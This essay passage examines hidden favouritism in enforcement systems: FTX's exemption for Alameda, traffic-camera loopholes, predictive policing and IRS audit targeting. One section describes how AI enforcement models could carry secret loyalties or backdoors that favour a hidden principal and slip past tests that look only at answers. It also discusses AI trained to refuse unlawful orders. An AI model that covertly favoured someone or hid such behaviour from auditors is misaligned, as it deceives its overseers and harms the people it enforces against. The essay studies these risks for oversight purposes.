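There was still a limit on how far below zero Alameda's balance could go, but FTX kept raising it. Wang testified that Alameda at one point passed the limit, and one of its traders asked Bankman-Fried whether it could continue borrowing. Bankman-Fried said yes, because the debt was still smaller than FTX's total trading revenue to date. He also suggested counting Alameda's other assets, including FTT, a token FTX had issued. Wang said he had found this reasonable at the time.

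The line of credit eventually reached $65 billion, according to the evidence that Judge Parker (2026) summarised for the federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. By FTX's own account, the assets on its platforms in 2021 totalled about $15 billion. The credit limit was more than four times that amount, so it did little to restrict how much could be taken.

Both regulators alleged that Bankman-Fried ordered these changes and that Wang and other engineers wrote or approved the code. Wang told the jury, "He asked us to do it, so we did it." In a separate complaint, the SEC (2023) alleged that Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, was also among those who exempted Alameda.

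### What FTX concealed, and the market-maker defence

Bankman-Fried told the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2022, "There are no parties that have privileged access." Ellison told Bloomberg that Alameda got the same treatment as other market makers. FTX also gave investors audited financial statements that left out the line of credit.

Alameda had a second debt that didn't depend on the setting. For at least FTX's first two years, customers who deposited dollars often sent them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. The SEC alleged that FTX recorded the resulting debt in an internal account called "fiat@ftx.com", with nothing to connect it to Alameda. In 2022 FTX moved Alameda's share, more than $8 billion, to a different account, where the software automatically began charging interest. On Bankman-Fried's orders, FTX moved the debt again, to an interest-free account associated with a person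 who had no apparent link to Alameda. An examiner who found the "allow negative" setting and stopped there would have missed this exemption, because it depended only on which account held the debt.

FTX's collapse began outside the software, when a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet on 2 November 2022. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

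Bankman-Fried's lawyers said Alameda had the privileges because it was a market maker, a firm that always stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade when they want to. In cross-examination, they asked Wang whether he had told prosecutors that this was the reason for the "allow negative" setting. Axios reported that Wang said he didn't remember exactly, but partly agreed that market making explained the exemption from liquidation.

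The defence is somewhat plausible. If the software had sold off the main market maker's holdings in a crash, other customers might have had nobody to trade with. Parker himself said FTX gave Alameda the line of credit in exchange for making a market.

But FTX had other market makers, and if the SEC is right that Alameda was the only customer with these privileges, none of the others could run a negative balance or escape liquidation. A market maker needs credit to trade on the exchange, but Alameda could also withdraw what it borrowed and spend it elsewhere. And if the privileges were an ordinary part of market making, Bankman-Fried and Ellison had little reason to deny them.

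The regulators' complaints are only allegations, and Wang testified under a cooperation agreement, which gave him a motive to please prosecutors. This hardly matters for whether the code existed, since the defence disputed its purpose rather than its existence. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the convictions in June 2026. His crime was to take customers' money while telling them it was safe, which a company does not do merely by openly giving a market maker better terms.

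### When no line of code shows the exemption

An investigator who opened FTX's code could read "allow negative" and see which account had the setting. AI models are harder to read. During training, a computer adjusts a vast number of values inside the model until its answers match examples or its trainers approve of them. These values determine how the model behaves, but no one writes them by hand, and researchers can work out only part of what they encode. If such a model scores tax returns or reviews posts, an exemption can be hidden in at least three places.

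The simplest place to hide an exemption is in the written instructions that an operator gives the model with each case. An instruction to go easy on a certain firm works like an allowlist, and anyone who reads it will understand it. However, an operator can rewrite the instructions in a minute, so the examiner needs the version in force on the day of the decision.

An exemption can also come from the training data. If a city trains a model on ten years of decisions by officers who habitually let councillors off, the model may learn to do the same, even if nobody at the city wanted that. Or someone may have chosen the examples to produce that result. The model might behave identically in both cases, so the examiner would have to find out who assembled the data and why.

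The third place is the trained model, where a preference may remain after the instructions and the data are gone. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about the companies that created them. It compares this behavior with the companies' published standards, including OpenAI's rule that its assistant must not steer users through "selective emphasis or omission". Answering questions is not enforcement, and such a bias doesn't show that anyone put it there. But a model with this bias would be a poor choice to review complaints against the company that made it.

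If somebody put the leniency there intentionally, the model has a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to favour a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) calls the favoured party the "principal" and treats the loyalty as secret if operators, auditors and users don't know about it. Forethought, a research organisation, summarises that paper in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, whose definition requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally. A model that learned its leniency from old police decisions would therefore not have a secret loyalty, though the councillors would benefit just the same.

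Secret loyalties vary in what triggers them and in what the model then does. A model with a narrow loyalty might take one fixed action whenever it encounters a particular company's name, much like a flag in code. A model with a broad loyalty judges for itself when its principal's interests are at stake and how to serve them. If the principal is a councillor, the model might protect her brother's haulage firm even if nobody had listed it, and treat her allies more gently and her opponents more harshly.

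Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed was very hard at the time, because the work needed many skilled people. It expected this to become much easier as AI took over more of the work of building AI. Its main concern was a secretly loyal army, but the mechanism would be the same in a system that issues parking fines. Kwon and colleagues have since reported that researchers can already train such loyalties into models whose internal parameters are public, and that these loyalties can evade tests that look only at a model's answers. They also cite a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. None of these is a case of a secretly loyal model enforcing a law. A later section covers how well system audits can detect such loyalties.

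Ordinary computer security guards against tampering, but it will deal with hidden exemptions only if it also covers changes that the boss ordered. The policy paper *AI Integrity* (2026) defines an AI system's integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a secret change violates integrity even if it was authorised. Bankman-Fried had authorised every one of Alameda's privileges, and a check only for approval by the right person would have passed them all.

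### Does automation make favouritism rarer?

A police officer can recognise the mayor's car and wave it on, but a camera system can exempt her only if someone has given it her number plate. American police have wide freedom to choose which drivers to stop. In *Discretionless Policing* (2007), the law professor Elizabeth Joh argued that automated traffic enforcement could take over much of that work and leave less room for bias.

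In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) sees the appeal of automated enforcement, although he fears the result. He says a government could defend it as a way to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, if the software "treats identical violations identically". It might also be more accurate than human officials.

FTX's software treated all customers identically except one. Removing officers' discretion stops them from doing favours, but whoever decides what the software does can still make an exception.

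Rozenshtein adds that legislators set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook most minor breaches. If software catches every breach, the statute becomes far more severe than they intended. An exemption would then be worth more to whoever gets it. A councillor who now risks one speeding fine every few years has little reason to ask for a favour, but she might ask if she were fined every week.

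The pessimists' main argument is that automation replaces officials who can refuse a president's unlawful order, delay it or talk to a journalist. Until now, a president has needed such officials to carry the order out. Rozenshtein, who once worked at the US Justice Department, recalls that civil servants could slow a directive down or quietly misread it. Rozenshtein suggests that this friction, which advocates of strong presidential control regard as a defect, may help prevent tyranny.

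O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, explain why a human subordinate might resist an unlawful order. The law protects federal employees from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, and those who obey may face prosecution under a later president. Employees also have their own moral and political commitments. An AI system has none of these reasons to resist unless someone builds in a substitute, and its developers will probably design it to obey. It will also keep secrets by default, whereas employees have exposed many government scandals, including the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

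Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites various military commanders who refused orders during South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis. Their refusal probably prevented something worse.

An exemption is harder to hide when more people have to know about it. Suppose a city that uses traffic officers instead of cameras wants to exempt 500 cars. It would have to tell its 200 officers to let those cars go. If each officer has a 1% chance of reporting the instruction in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the city uses cameras and three engineers can create the exemption in software, the chance is about 3%, assuming each engineer is as likely as an officer to report it. The real difference would probably be smaller because colleagues influence one another, but the software exemption would still be easier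 to keep secret.

FTX is a difficult case for the view that automation makes exemptions easier to hide, because people wrote that exemption as they were told to. Several people at FTX and Alameda knew about the privileges before the collapse, and none of them told the public. Singh testified that he had wanted to resign over what he called "heinously criminal" conduct. Human involvement served as a check only after the collapse, when Wang, Ellison and Singh testified. Prosecutors also had a secret recording of a meeting at which Ellison told Alameda's staff that Bankman-Fried knew the firm was repaying its loans with customers' money.

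AI agents might provide better evidence than that. Forethought says they are in principle much easier to check than people, because they write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can search. Wang couldn't entirely settle from memory what the "allow negative" setting was for, but a log of the request to write it might have. Written reasoning may leave out the real motive, though, and the records help only if someone keeps them. Forethought also notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain any data, so the government holds whatever evidence there is.

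Joh and the pessimists can both be right, because Joh was concerned with the officer at the roadside and the pessimists are concerned with whoever is in charge. Automation probably reduces the many small favours that officers do for people they know, but makes one large favour from the top easier to grant and hide. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is bigger. In the case of the councillors' 500 cars, the second effect is the concern.

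### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If automation removes the officials who might have objected to a hidden exemption, one answer is to build AI that refuses unlawful orders. Researchers call this law-following AI. As Forethought describes it, developers would train government AI systems to follow the law and not merely instructions. If an AI agent that maintained the city's camera software were ordered to skip the councillors' plates, it would find nothing in the statute to justify the order and refuse.

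A problem arises when the police ask the same agent to skip an undercover car, because the two orders might look identical, each consisting of a number plate and an official's name. Forethought noted in 2025 that an AI system may lack the context to judge whether an action is illegal. The agent could ask for proof, but the police have good reasons not to put details of undercover work into a traffic system. It could take the official's word, but then a dishonest official could get an exemption just by lying.

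Lawful discretion causes another difficulty. The agent would fine the father who sped to hospital if it rejected every departure from the written rule, but if it accepted any appeal to discretion, it would accept one on behalf of the councillors. To avoid both errors, it would have to decide how much legal risk to tolerate, which lawyers routinely disagree about. Forethought's later list of open questions includes which laws such a system should follow and how it should decide that an action probably breaks one. Rozenshtein, who mentions the idea as one possible remedy, says that researchers still have to work out how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

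It also matters whose reading of the law an AI system follows. The attorney general defended the TikTok letters as within the president's powers, so a system that deferred to the government's lawyers would have drafted them, while one that relied on its own reading might have refused. Many people who dislike the letters would still be uneasy about software overruling an attorney general. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, needs reform so that biased opinions can't be used to approve harmful uses of AI.

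Kolt thinks a deeper obstacle is that legislators wrote existing law for humans. He also expects AI agents to help write and interpret the law, including the rules that govern them. An agent could then obey the law perfectly because it had helped shape what the law required.

Whoever can train a model to follow the law can also train it to make an exception. A model with a secret loyalty to a person or group would look law-abiding in every case that didn't concern them. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open the research question of how Congress and the public could be confident that a government system contains no backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes it behave lawlessly under certain conditions.

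A more modest duty, to record and report, may be easier to build. Forethought wants the US government to log its use of AI comprehensively, treat the logs as official records, and have software flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly ask whether government AI could report abuses to Congress by itself. In an enforcement system, the AI could record every instruction to treat a named person, account or vehicle differently and send the record to an inspector. The AI wouldn't have to decide whether the instruction was lawful. The inspector could approve an exemption for undercover cars and question one for councillors.

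Such a duty would have caught an order to create the "allow negative" setting, provided the record went to someone Bankman-Fried didn't control. But it would not catch the tax office's target, because the target isn't an instruction about anyone in particular.

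## Exemptions in traffic cameras and police systems

A traffic camera records a number plate, but the operator has to look up an address before it can send a fine. In California and Colorado, that look-up failed for public officials for years, although nobody had programmed the cameras to skip their plates.

### How California's address protection stopped fines

California once let anyone with a legitimate reason use a plate number to get the owner's home address from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). This endangered police officers and judges, whom criminals might want to find. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Bill Analysis* (2010), a 1986 law let a list of officials keep their addresses confidential. Courts, police forces and certain government agencies could still obtain them.

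The exemption came from the way the DMV kept these records. For a protected official, the record showed only the employer's name, and staff had to retrieve the home address by hand. Gress (2010) reports in *Bill Analysis*, written for a state senate committee, that the DMV sometimes took longer than the law allowed. A parking agency had 15 days to send a notice, and a toll agency had 21, or 66 if it couldn't get the address. Many agencies also used private contractors, who had no right to request a protected address, so the agency had to go through a court or the police, and some didn't bother.

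So the exemption applied at the penalty stage. The camera photographed the car and the operator had a record of the breach, but the driver received no notice.

The list of protected people kept growing. By 2010 it included legislators, public defenders, police dispatchers and child abuse investigators, along with their spouses and children. Retired police officers could keep the protection for life. ABC7 News' *Loophole lets CA gov't workers not pay fines* also lists museum security officers and city council members, and counts 1,800 state and local agencies whose staff could qualify. The DMV held about 1.5 million protected records.

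The Orange County Register, a newspaper, revealed in April 2008 that a million cars had shielded plates, according to a summary by IRE (2008), an association of investigative journalists. The plates could let their owners run red lights and toll booths and avoid parking fines. Police officers could also tell from the plates that a driver was a colleague or a colleague's relative, and many then gave only a warning, a kind of favour older than the camera loophole.

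The Assembly Committee on Appropriations put the cost to agencies in Orange County at more than $5 million over five years. An opinion piece republished by the ACLU of Southern California cites the Register's count of 14,535 unpaid trips on one toll road in five years, or about eight a day. Reason's *Above the Law* (2010) reports that toll bridges in the San Francisco Bay Area were losing $10,000 a month. These figures don't show how many of the 1.5 million people left tolls unpaid. The legislator Jeff Miller told ABC7 News that some workers in his district had used a toll road hundreds of times without paying, so a few frequent offenders could account for much of the loss.

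### Why California did not close the gap

The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that would have given fine collectors the home addresses. He argued that collectors could already send the fine to the driver's workplace, and that the DMV could demand unpaid fines when the driver renewed the car's registration. He also objected to the cost of manual searches and feared that officers' addresses would leak.

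The worry about a leak was reasonable, but reaching drivers through their workplace was harder than he suggested, because DMV records gave the employer's name without an address. To fix this, Miller's 2010 bill would have required protected drivers to supply a work address, paused the time limits on notices until the DMV provided that address, and blocked registration renewals for drivers with unpaid fines. The state sheriffs' association supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it 76 to 0. The California Legislature's *Current Bill Status* (2010) records that it died in the Senate's appropriations committee that November.

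Gress was less convinced that the state needed the bill. The DMV had a process for releasing addresses, and if the problem was delay, legislators could give agencies more time. The Assembly's analysts instead suggested repealing the officials' special protection. A 1989 law, passed after a stalker murdered someone, had made every driver's home address confidential, and the DMV knew of no case since then of anyone using its address data for a crime.

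The analysts distinguish between two kinds of secrecy that the 1986 law had treated as one. Keeping a judge's address from a stalker protects the judge, but keeping it from the toll agency mostly helps the judge avoid tolls. Withholding it from the agency might still be useful if toll agencies leak addresses, though ordinary drivers face that risk too.

The exemption from fines seems to have begun as an error. After 2008 the legislature knew about it and left it in place, so it became an exemption the state tolerated rather than a hidden one.

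The California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024) still protects judges, prosecutors and the legislature's own members. The Automobile Club of Southern California's *2025 Digest of Traffic Legislation* (2024) describes a 2024 amendment that lets agencies ask the DMV to end the protection for employees they have dismissed. Meanwhile, California is installing more cameras. Feder (2026), in *LA Just Powered Up Speed Cameras*, reported that Los Angeles switched on the first 25 of a planned 125 speed cameras in October 2026, with warnings at first and then fines of up to $500. Whether protected drivers will escape those fines depends on how the city gets their addresses and how long that takes, so an examiner there should ask about both.

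### Colorado's missing plates

Colorado had a smaller exemption that was easier to trace. The state gave its 100 legislators special plates, which they could decline. The Denver magazine 5280 explained that the state issued these plates directly instead of through the DMV, so they weren't linked to a car's registration. Legislators carried their ordinary plates inside the car in case an officer pulled them over, but traffic cameras couldn't read them there.

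A Denver television station discovered in 2013 that state legislators weren't getting speed-camera tickets, and then that the same gap let them avoid paying parking debts. CBS News' *Special License Plates Give State Lawmakers Free Parking* reports that Denver identified 16 legislative plates with $2,100 in unpaid parking fines and penalties. The neighbouring city of Aurora couldn't send camera tickets to legislators either.

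Denver's spokesperson agreed that legislators could ignore parking tickets without consequences and called this "the glitch in the system". She first said the city would find the legislators and make them pay, but later said this would cost too much and might be too difficult. That may well have been true of collecting $2,100, but the city could have written to the 16 legislators at the state capitol for only the cost of postage.

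Several legislators told the station that they wanted to abolish the plates. A bill to do so failed in February 2014. Its sponsor told the Associated Press (2014) that he couldn't persuade enough colleagues and had let it miss a deadline. A second bill, then still pending, would have closed the gap just as well by keeping the plates and linking them to the cars' registrations.

A missing record can exempt people from enforcement even if no one has favoured them. Speed cameras in Poland were effectively unable to catch Ukrainian cars until a data-exchange agreement between the two countries took effect in June 2026, according to Komersant's *Poland will send traffic tickets from traffic cameras to owners of cars*. The technical fault resembles Colorado's, but Colorado's legislators had the power to fix theirs.

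### Kerala: a denial that was hard to check

The Indian state of Kerala introduced AI traffic cameras in 2023. The state had exempted certain categories of vehicle, but Onmanorama (2023) still reported 36 violations by government and VIP vehicles in two days. These early figures gave some reason to doubt a suspicion that soon arose, that politicians were escaping the fines.

That August the transport minister, Antony Raju, denied that the system spared VIPs. Kerala Kaumudi (2023) reported him as saying that in one month the cameras had caught 19 members of the state assembly, 10 members of the national parliament and 328 government vehicles. One MP had broken the rules ten times. Raju said the state was taking steps to collect the fines.

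His figures are evidence against an allowlist inside the cameras, at least one that covered every politician. They are much weaker evidence about the penalty stage, because a recorded violation doesn't always lead to a paid fine. The system was breaking down for everybody at that stage. Keltron, the state-owned company that sent out the notices, was told to send 2.5 million a year and stopped at that number because it hadn't settled its contract with the transport department. Onmanorama (2024) found that 4 million of the 6.4 million violators caught on camera never received a notice. The state lost about 2 billion rupees.

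This is structural neglect on a huge scale, and it would make a favour hard to detect, because a politician who gets no notice looks ordinary when five in eight violators get none. An examiner could compare politicians' and government vehicles with other vehicles caught in the same month. If 80% of the others got a notice and only 10% of the politicians did, the contract dispute couldn't explain the difference. A comparison with the whole year would be misleading, because drivers caught before Keltron reached its limit were much more likely to be fined.

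### Open exemptions, and secret lists with little evidence

Officials can also escape fines under published rules. SAnews' *Govt explains traffic fines related to state vehicles* (2012) reports the South African government's explanation that speeding fines against ministers' cars could be set aside if a member of the special protection unit was driving on duty and with due regard for other people's safety. The car also had to have a siren, with either the siren or identification lamps on. Because this exemption was tied to the driver's duties, it is easier to defend than a blanket exemption for politicians, but it depends on a reliable check that the siren or lamps were on.

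Verra, a private contractor, reviews New York City's camera images and rejects those of emergency vehicles under a lawful exemption. The city comptroller counted around 320,000 such rejections in the first half of 2023, or nearly 1,800 a day, according to Streetsblog NYC (2024). Many were presumably ambulances and fire engines on their way to an emergency. But at that volume, a few hundred improper rejections would be easy to miss unless someone compared a sample with dispatch records.

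There is much less evidence of secret lists of exempt cars in Russia or Ukraine. The closest well-documented Russian case concerns the flashing lights that let officials' cars push through traffic. When Vladimir Putin was prime minister, the newspaper Vedomosti found at least 1,123 cars with these lights, although the published rules allowed only 964. The Moscow Times' *'Hundreds' of Undeclared Emergency Lights* attributes the gap to clauses in government orders marked for official use only. This shows that the government kept part of an exemption out of the published rules, but it isn't evidence that traffic cameras ignored those cars.

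The evidence is also thin for "red lists" in Chinese surveillance platforms, meaning lists of officials whom police searches would leave out. A security researcher known as NetAskari recently found an unsecured Chinese police dashboard containing files on almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021. The files included passport photos, private phone numbers and visa details, according to DW. They are good evidence of whom the police were watching but don't reveal a red list, since an official might be missing from such a database simply because the police had no interest in him.

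Better proof would be a table of names that the software removes from search results, or the code that removes them. A test search could also help if it found no match for an official whose face appeared on camera but did find matches for other people in the same footage.

### Predictive policing and the crimes nobody records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. It can spare whole groups of offenders without listing them, by leaving out the kinds of crime they commit. If the records are mostly of burglaries, car thefts and street drug dealing, the software will send officers to places where those happen. It can't send them to an accountant's office, because fraud victims often don't know they are victims and so don't report it, and fraud committed by email doesn't happen in a place officers can patrol.

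Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month. The police have patrolled the first more heavily, so they have recorded 30 offences there and 10 in the second. The software divides 40 patrols in the same proportion, and each patrol records one offence. The next month's records again show 30 and 10, which looks like a successful prediction. If the software sent all 40 patrols to the district with the higher count, that month's records would show no offences in the second district.

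Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a simulated population of the city with a national survey of drug use, then compared the result with the drug crimes police recorded in 2010. Estimated use was spread across much of the city, while the police records were concentrated in a few mostly poor and non-white neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac then applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading product at the time, to the police records to generate predictions for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates.

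The study was a simulation, and PredPol said it didn't use its software to predict drug crime. By contrast, a randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of people arrested by patrols guided by an algorithm and patrols guided by human crime analysts. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler published the trial in 2018. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, but the randomised design is a strength. The trial suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it can't show whether both were missing the same offenders, since both worked from recorded crime.

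Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, another early user, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica and shut down at the end of 2023, after which SoundThinking, a larger police technology firm, took over some of its staff and technology. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but software that ranks places can fall outside that ban.

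The best-known product built on this idea is gone, but AI companies still sell police forces the same promise of finding patterns in large amounts of data, according to Vagle's 2026 essay *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. Vagle warns that such tools can make it harder to hold the police to account, because officers defer to results they can't explain. Those officers will also struggle to explain why the software never selects certain streets.

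### What to ask of a camera or a police database

Existing audits of camera systems often deal with other problems. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *OIG Found Improvements to City's Traffic Camera Program, but Issues Remain* (2026) criticised reviewers for spending too little time on each case and found that the city owed motorists more than $770,000 in overpayments. WTOP's *Are Montgomery County's speed cameras working properly?* (2025) reports that an inspector general in Maryland found that the county's police had no written policy for making sure that staff carried out the required daily camera tests. Neither audit's findings would show whether a councillor had been let off.

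Lithuania's anti-corruption agency, Specialiųjų tyrimų tarnyba, came closer to that question in *Išvada dėl korupcijos rizikos analizės* (2019), which examined how police handled penalties from fixed speed cameras. The agency criticised the unclear division of work between police units and called for better internal controls. It analysed corruption risks, which is different from finding that someone had taken a bribe or done a favour.

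The cases above suggest some more direct questions:

- How many recorded breaches ended without a penalty, and why? The answer should separate failed address searches, rejections at review, missed deadlines and cancellations.
- Do the failures cluster by type of plate or by employer? In Colorado, a list of failed searches sorted by plate type would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon.
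- Who can add a car to an exemption list, and who outside the operator can inspect it? California keeps a non-public register of government and other fee-exempt vehicles that carry ordinary plates. The section of its code reproduced by FindLaw provides for inquiries by sheriffs, police chiefs and judges about alleged traffic violations.
- Does a police database hide any names from searches, and does it record when it has done so? An examiner who sees only the search results can't distinguish a hidden record from one that never existed.
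- What offences does the training data leave out? For predictive software, this is more useful than asking whether the program contains anybody's name.

Logs help only if their entries are specific. A Milwaukee police officer ran more than 120 plate-reader searches to follow someone he was dating and gave the reason each time as "investigation", according to Sheridan's *We're privacy hawks. Here's why we're alarmed by license plate readers* (ACLU of Massachusetts, 2026). An official who removed a friend's car from a database could enter the same vague reason.

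Abuses like this have led legislators to propose limits on plate readers, which record every passing car. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1013 (Cervantes)* (2026) analyses one such bill in California. LAist reports that the bill would limit how long police keep the data, how they access it and who they share it with. Police agencies and unions opposed it, and the governor had vetoed a similar bill the year before.

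Speed cameras are also spreading. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 289* (2025) created a programme for work zones on state highways. In Massachusetts, Sheridan supports the privacy rules in two pending bills, S.2344 and H.3754, which would let towns use cameras against speeding and other violations. The rules would allow a photograph only when a violation occurred, require the operator to delete it within 48 hours of the case's final resolution, and prohibit using the data for anything except processing violations.

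Like California's rule on destroying photographs, these protections could remove evidence of a hidden exemption. If the software did not count a councillor's speeding as a violation, the camera would take no photograph. If an official cancelled her fine, the photograph would be destroyed two days after the case closed. A strict reading of the limit on use might also stop an examiner from looking at photographs that still existed.

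Legislators could avoid much of this conflict by naming system audits as a permitted use and requiring operators to keep a small record after deleting the photograph. The record could contain the date, the camera, the recorded speed, the reason no fine was issued and the login of whoever closed the case, but not the plate or the driver's name. An examiner could then see that one official had cancelled 60 fines in a month, but could prove whose fines they were only if the operator kept the plates under seal for longer.

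## Exemptions in tax enforcement

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) examines fewer than one individual return in 200, so a taxpayer whom it had secretly decided never to examine would look like almost everyone else. But much of the uneven treatment that researchers have found in tax enforcement arises without any secret decision, from what the IRS programs its software to look for and what its examiners are able to find.

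### How the IRS chooses a return

The cheapest check is third-party matching. Employers and banks tell the IRS what they paid each person, and software compares those figures with the person's tax return. If a bank reports $900 of interest and the return shows none, the IRS sends a letter proposing more tax. The IRS doesn't count these letters as audits.

Matching works only where someone else reports the income. For the years 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that people failed to report about 1% of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. For income with little or no outside reporting, such as the profits of many small businesses, the estimate was 55%.

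To find errors that matching can't catch, the IRS scores returns by how likely they are to be wrong, and staff review those with high scores. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the software has historically been a classification model, which predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. The IRS keeps the formula secret so that people can't tailor their returns to it. It also examines a random sample of returns, because building the formula requires knowing what errors look like in returns that nobody would have suspected.

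The IRS has started using AI for some of this work. In September 2023 it announced that it had used AI to help choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for examination. Their assets averaged more than $10 billion. It has also used AI to pick returns for its research sample. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS had not finished documenting those models. Without that documentation, an outsider would struggle to work out why the software had passed over a particular return.

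Official tax audit rates by income are incomplete for recent years and keep rising, because the IRS can open an audit years after it receives a return. The GAO calculated in 2022 that the overall rate had fallen from 0.9% for tax year 2010 to 0.25% for 2019, with the largest declines among people with incomes of $200,000 or more. People with incomes under $25,000 still had an above-average rate. By 2024 the IRS put its rate for people with incomes above $10 million at 11% for tax year 2019, and it planned to reach 16.5% for 2026.

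That plan depended on staff whom the IRS no longer has. In the first half of 2025 it lost about a quarter of its revenue agents, who handle complicated cases, according to the Treasury's inspector general for tax. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* reports that earlier budget cuts led the IRS to lose 15% of the examiners who work by post and a larger share of those with specialist skills. Both losses favour rich taxpayers, because their returns need specialists to examine them.

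### How the choice of target decides who is examined

Suppose a tax office can examine two kinds of return, those from low-paid workers who claim a tax credit and those from owners of complicated businesses.

| | Worker claiming a credit | Business owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return is wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Unpaid tax if it is wrong | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Average unpaid tax per examination | $1,200 | $20,000 |
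| Staff time per examination | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| Average unpaid tax per hour | $600 | $500 |

The office will choose the workers if it wants as many examinations as possible to find an error. It will also choose them, by a narrow margin, if it wants the most tax per hour of staff time. It will choose the business owners if it wants the most unpaid tax per examination. Under the first two targets, the office might never examine a business owner, even though no owner is on an allowlist.

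*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* tested the same choice on real returns, using the results of random audits from 2010 to 2014. When the model predicted how much tax was missing instead of whether a return was wrong, audits shifted substantially towards high-income people and the IRS would have collected more. More flexible models that still predicted only whether a return was wrong shifted audits from high-income to middle-income people. Focusing narrowly on revenue per dollar spent also shifted audits away from the rich, because the IRS can audit poorer people cheaply by post.

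It is reasonable for a tax office with a fixed budget to consider cost, but which audits are worth their cost depends on what the office counts as revenue. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and colleagues, 2023) includes the extra tax that people pay in the years after an audit. It estimates that another dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. A target that ignores later years therefore understates the return on staff time spent auditing the rich.

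### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

The best-known study of the effects a target can have concerns race. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues had access to about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and records of roughly 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each person was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They checked the method against North Carolina voter records, which include the race people state when they register.

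The researchers had only probabilities for taxpayers' race, and errors in these could bias the result in either direction. They therefore used two estimators, one that should give too low a result and one that should give too high a result under conditions they tested. By these estimates, the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that is worth most to those with children. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, but that explained only a small part of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers much more often than others.

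The researchers then used random tax audits to simulate other ways of choosing among these claimants. If the IRS had looked for the most unreported tax, it would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate. The gap appeared when the simulation selected returns to minimise the number of examinations that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. Limiting the number of complicated returns selected, such as those with business income, had a similar effect. A claimant who wrongly lists a child is easy to catch by post, whereas one who hides $30,000 of business income owes more but takes longer to investigate.

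This is strong evidence about how the gap could arise, though the simulations don't reproduce the IRS's software. The IRS did not use race as an input, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone there wanted this result. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the finding. In September the IRS said it would substantially reduce the number of audits focused on the credit.

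The taxpayers whom the old target spared were mostly not millionaires, because the main comparison was among low-paid people. The study shows how to recognise structural neglect when the code contains no trace of bias. An examiner would have found no reference to race in the software, and would have had to ask what the IRS had optimised it to find.

### Evasion that random tax audits miss

Choosing tax returns for audit at random, if done honestly, prevents officials from skipping their friends. But the IRS can still fail to find a rich person's hidden money when it audits their return.

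Guyton, Langetieg, Reck and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, combined random tax audits from 2006 to 2013 with records of people who later admitted to having offshore accounts, to look for money that examiners had missed. Among those people who had already been through a random audit, examiners had discovered the offshore evasion in only about 7% of cases. Examiners also seldom followed income through partnerships and similar businesses, whose profits appear on the owners' own tax returns.

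After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that the top 1% failed to report more than 20% of their true income, compared with about 7% for the bottom half. Sophisticated evasion that random audits had not detected accounted for about 6 percentage points of the top 1%'s figure. They estimated that collecting all the unpaid income tax owed by the top 1% would raise about $175 billion a year.

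Estimates of total evasion are less certain than the finding that examiners missed offshore accounts. Researchers who estimate undetected evasion must assume how much an average examiner overlooks and whose income it is, and other economists have disputed such estimates. Most of the offshore evidence also dates from before foreign banks began reporting American customers' accounts to the IRS under a 2010 law, so examiners may catch more of this evasion now.

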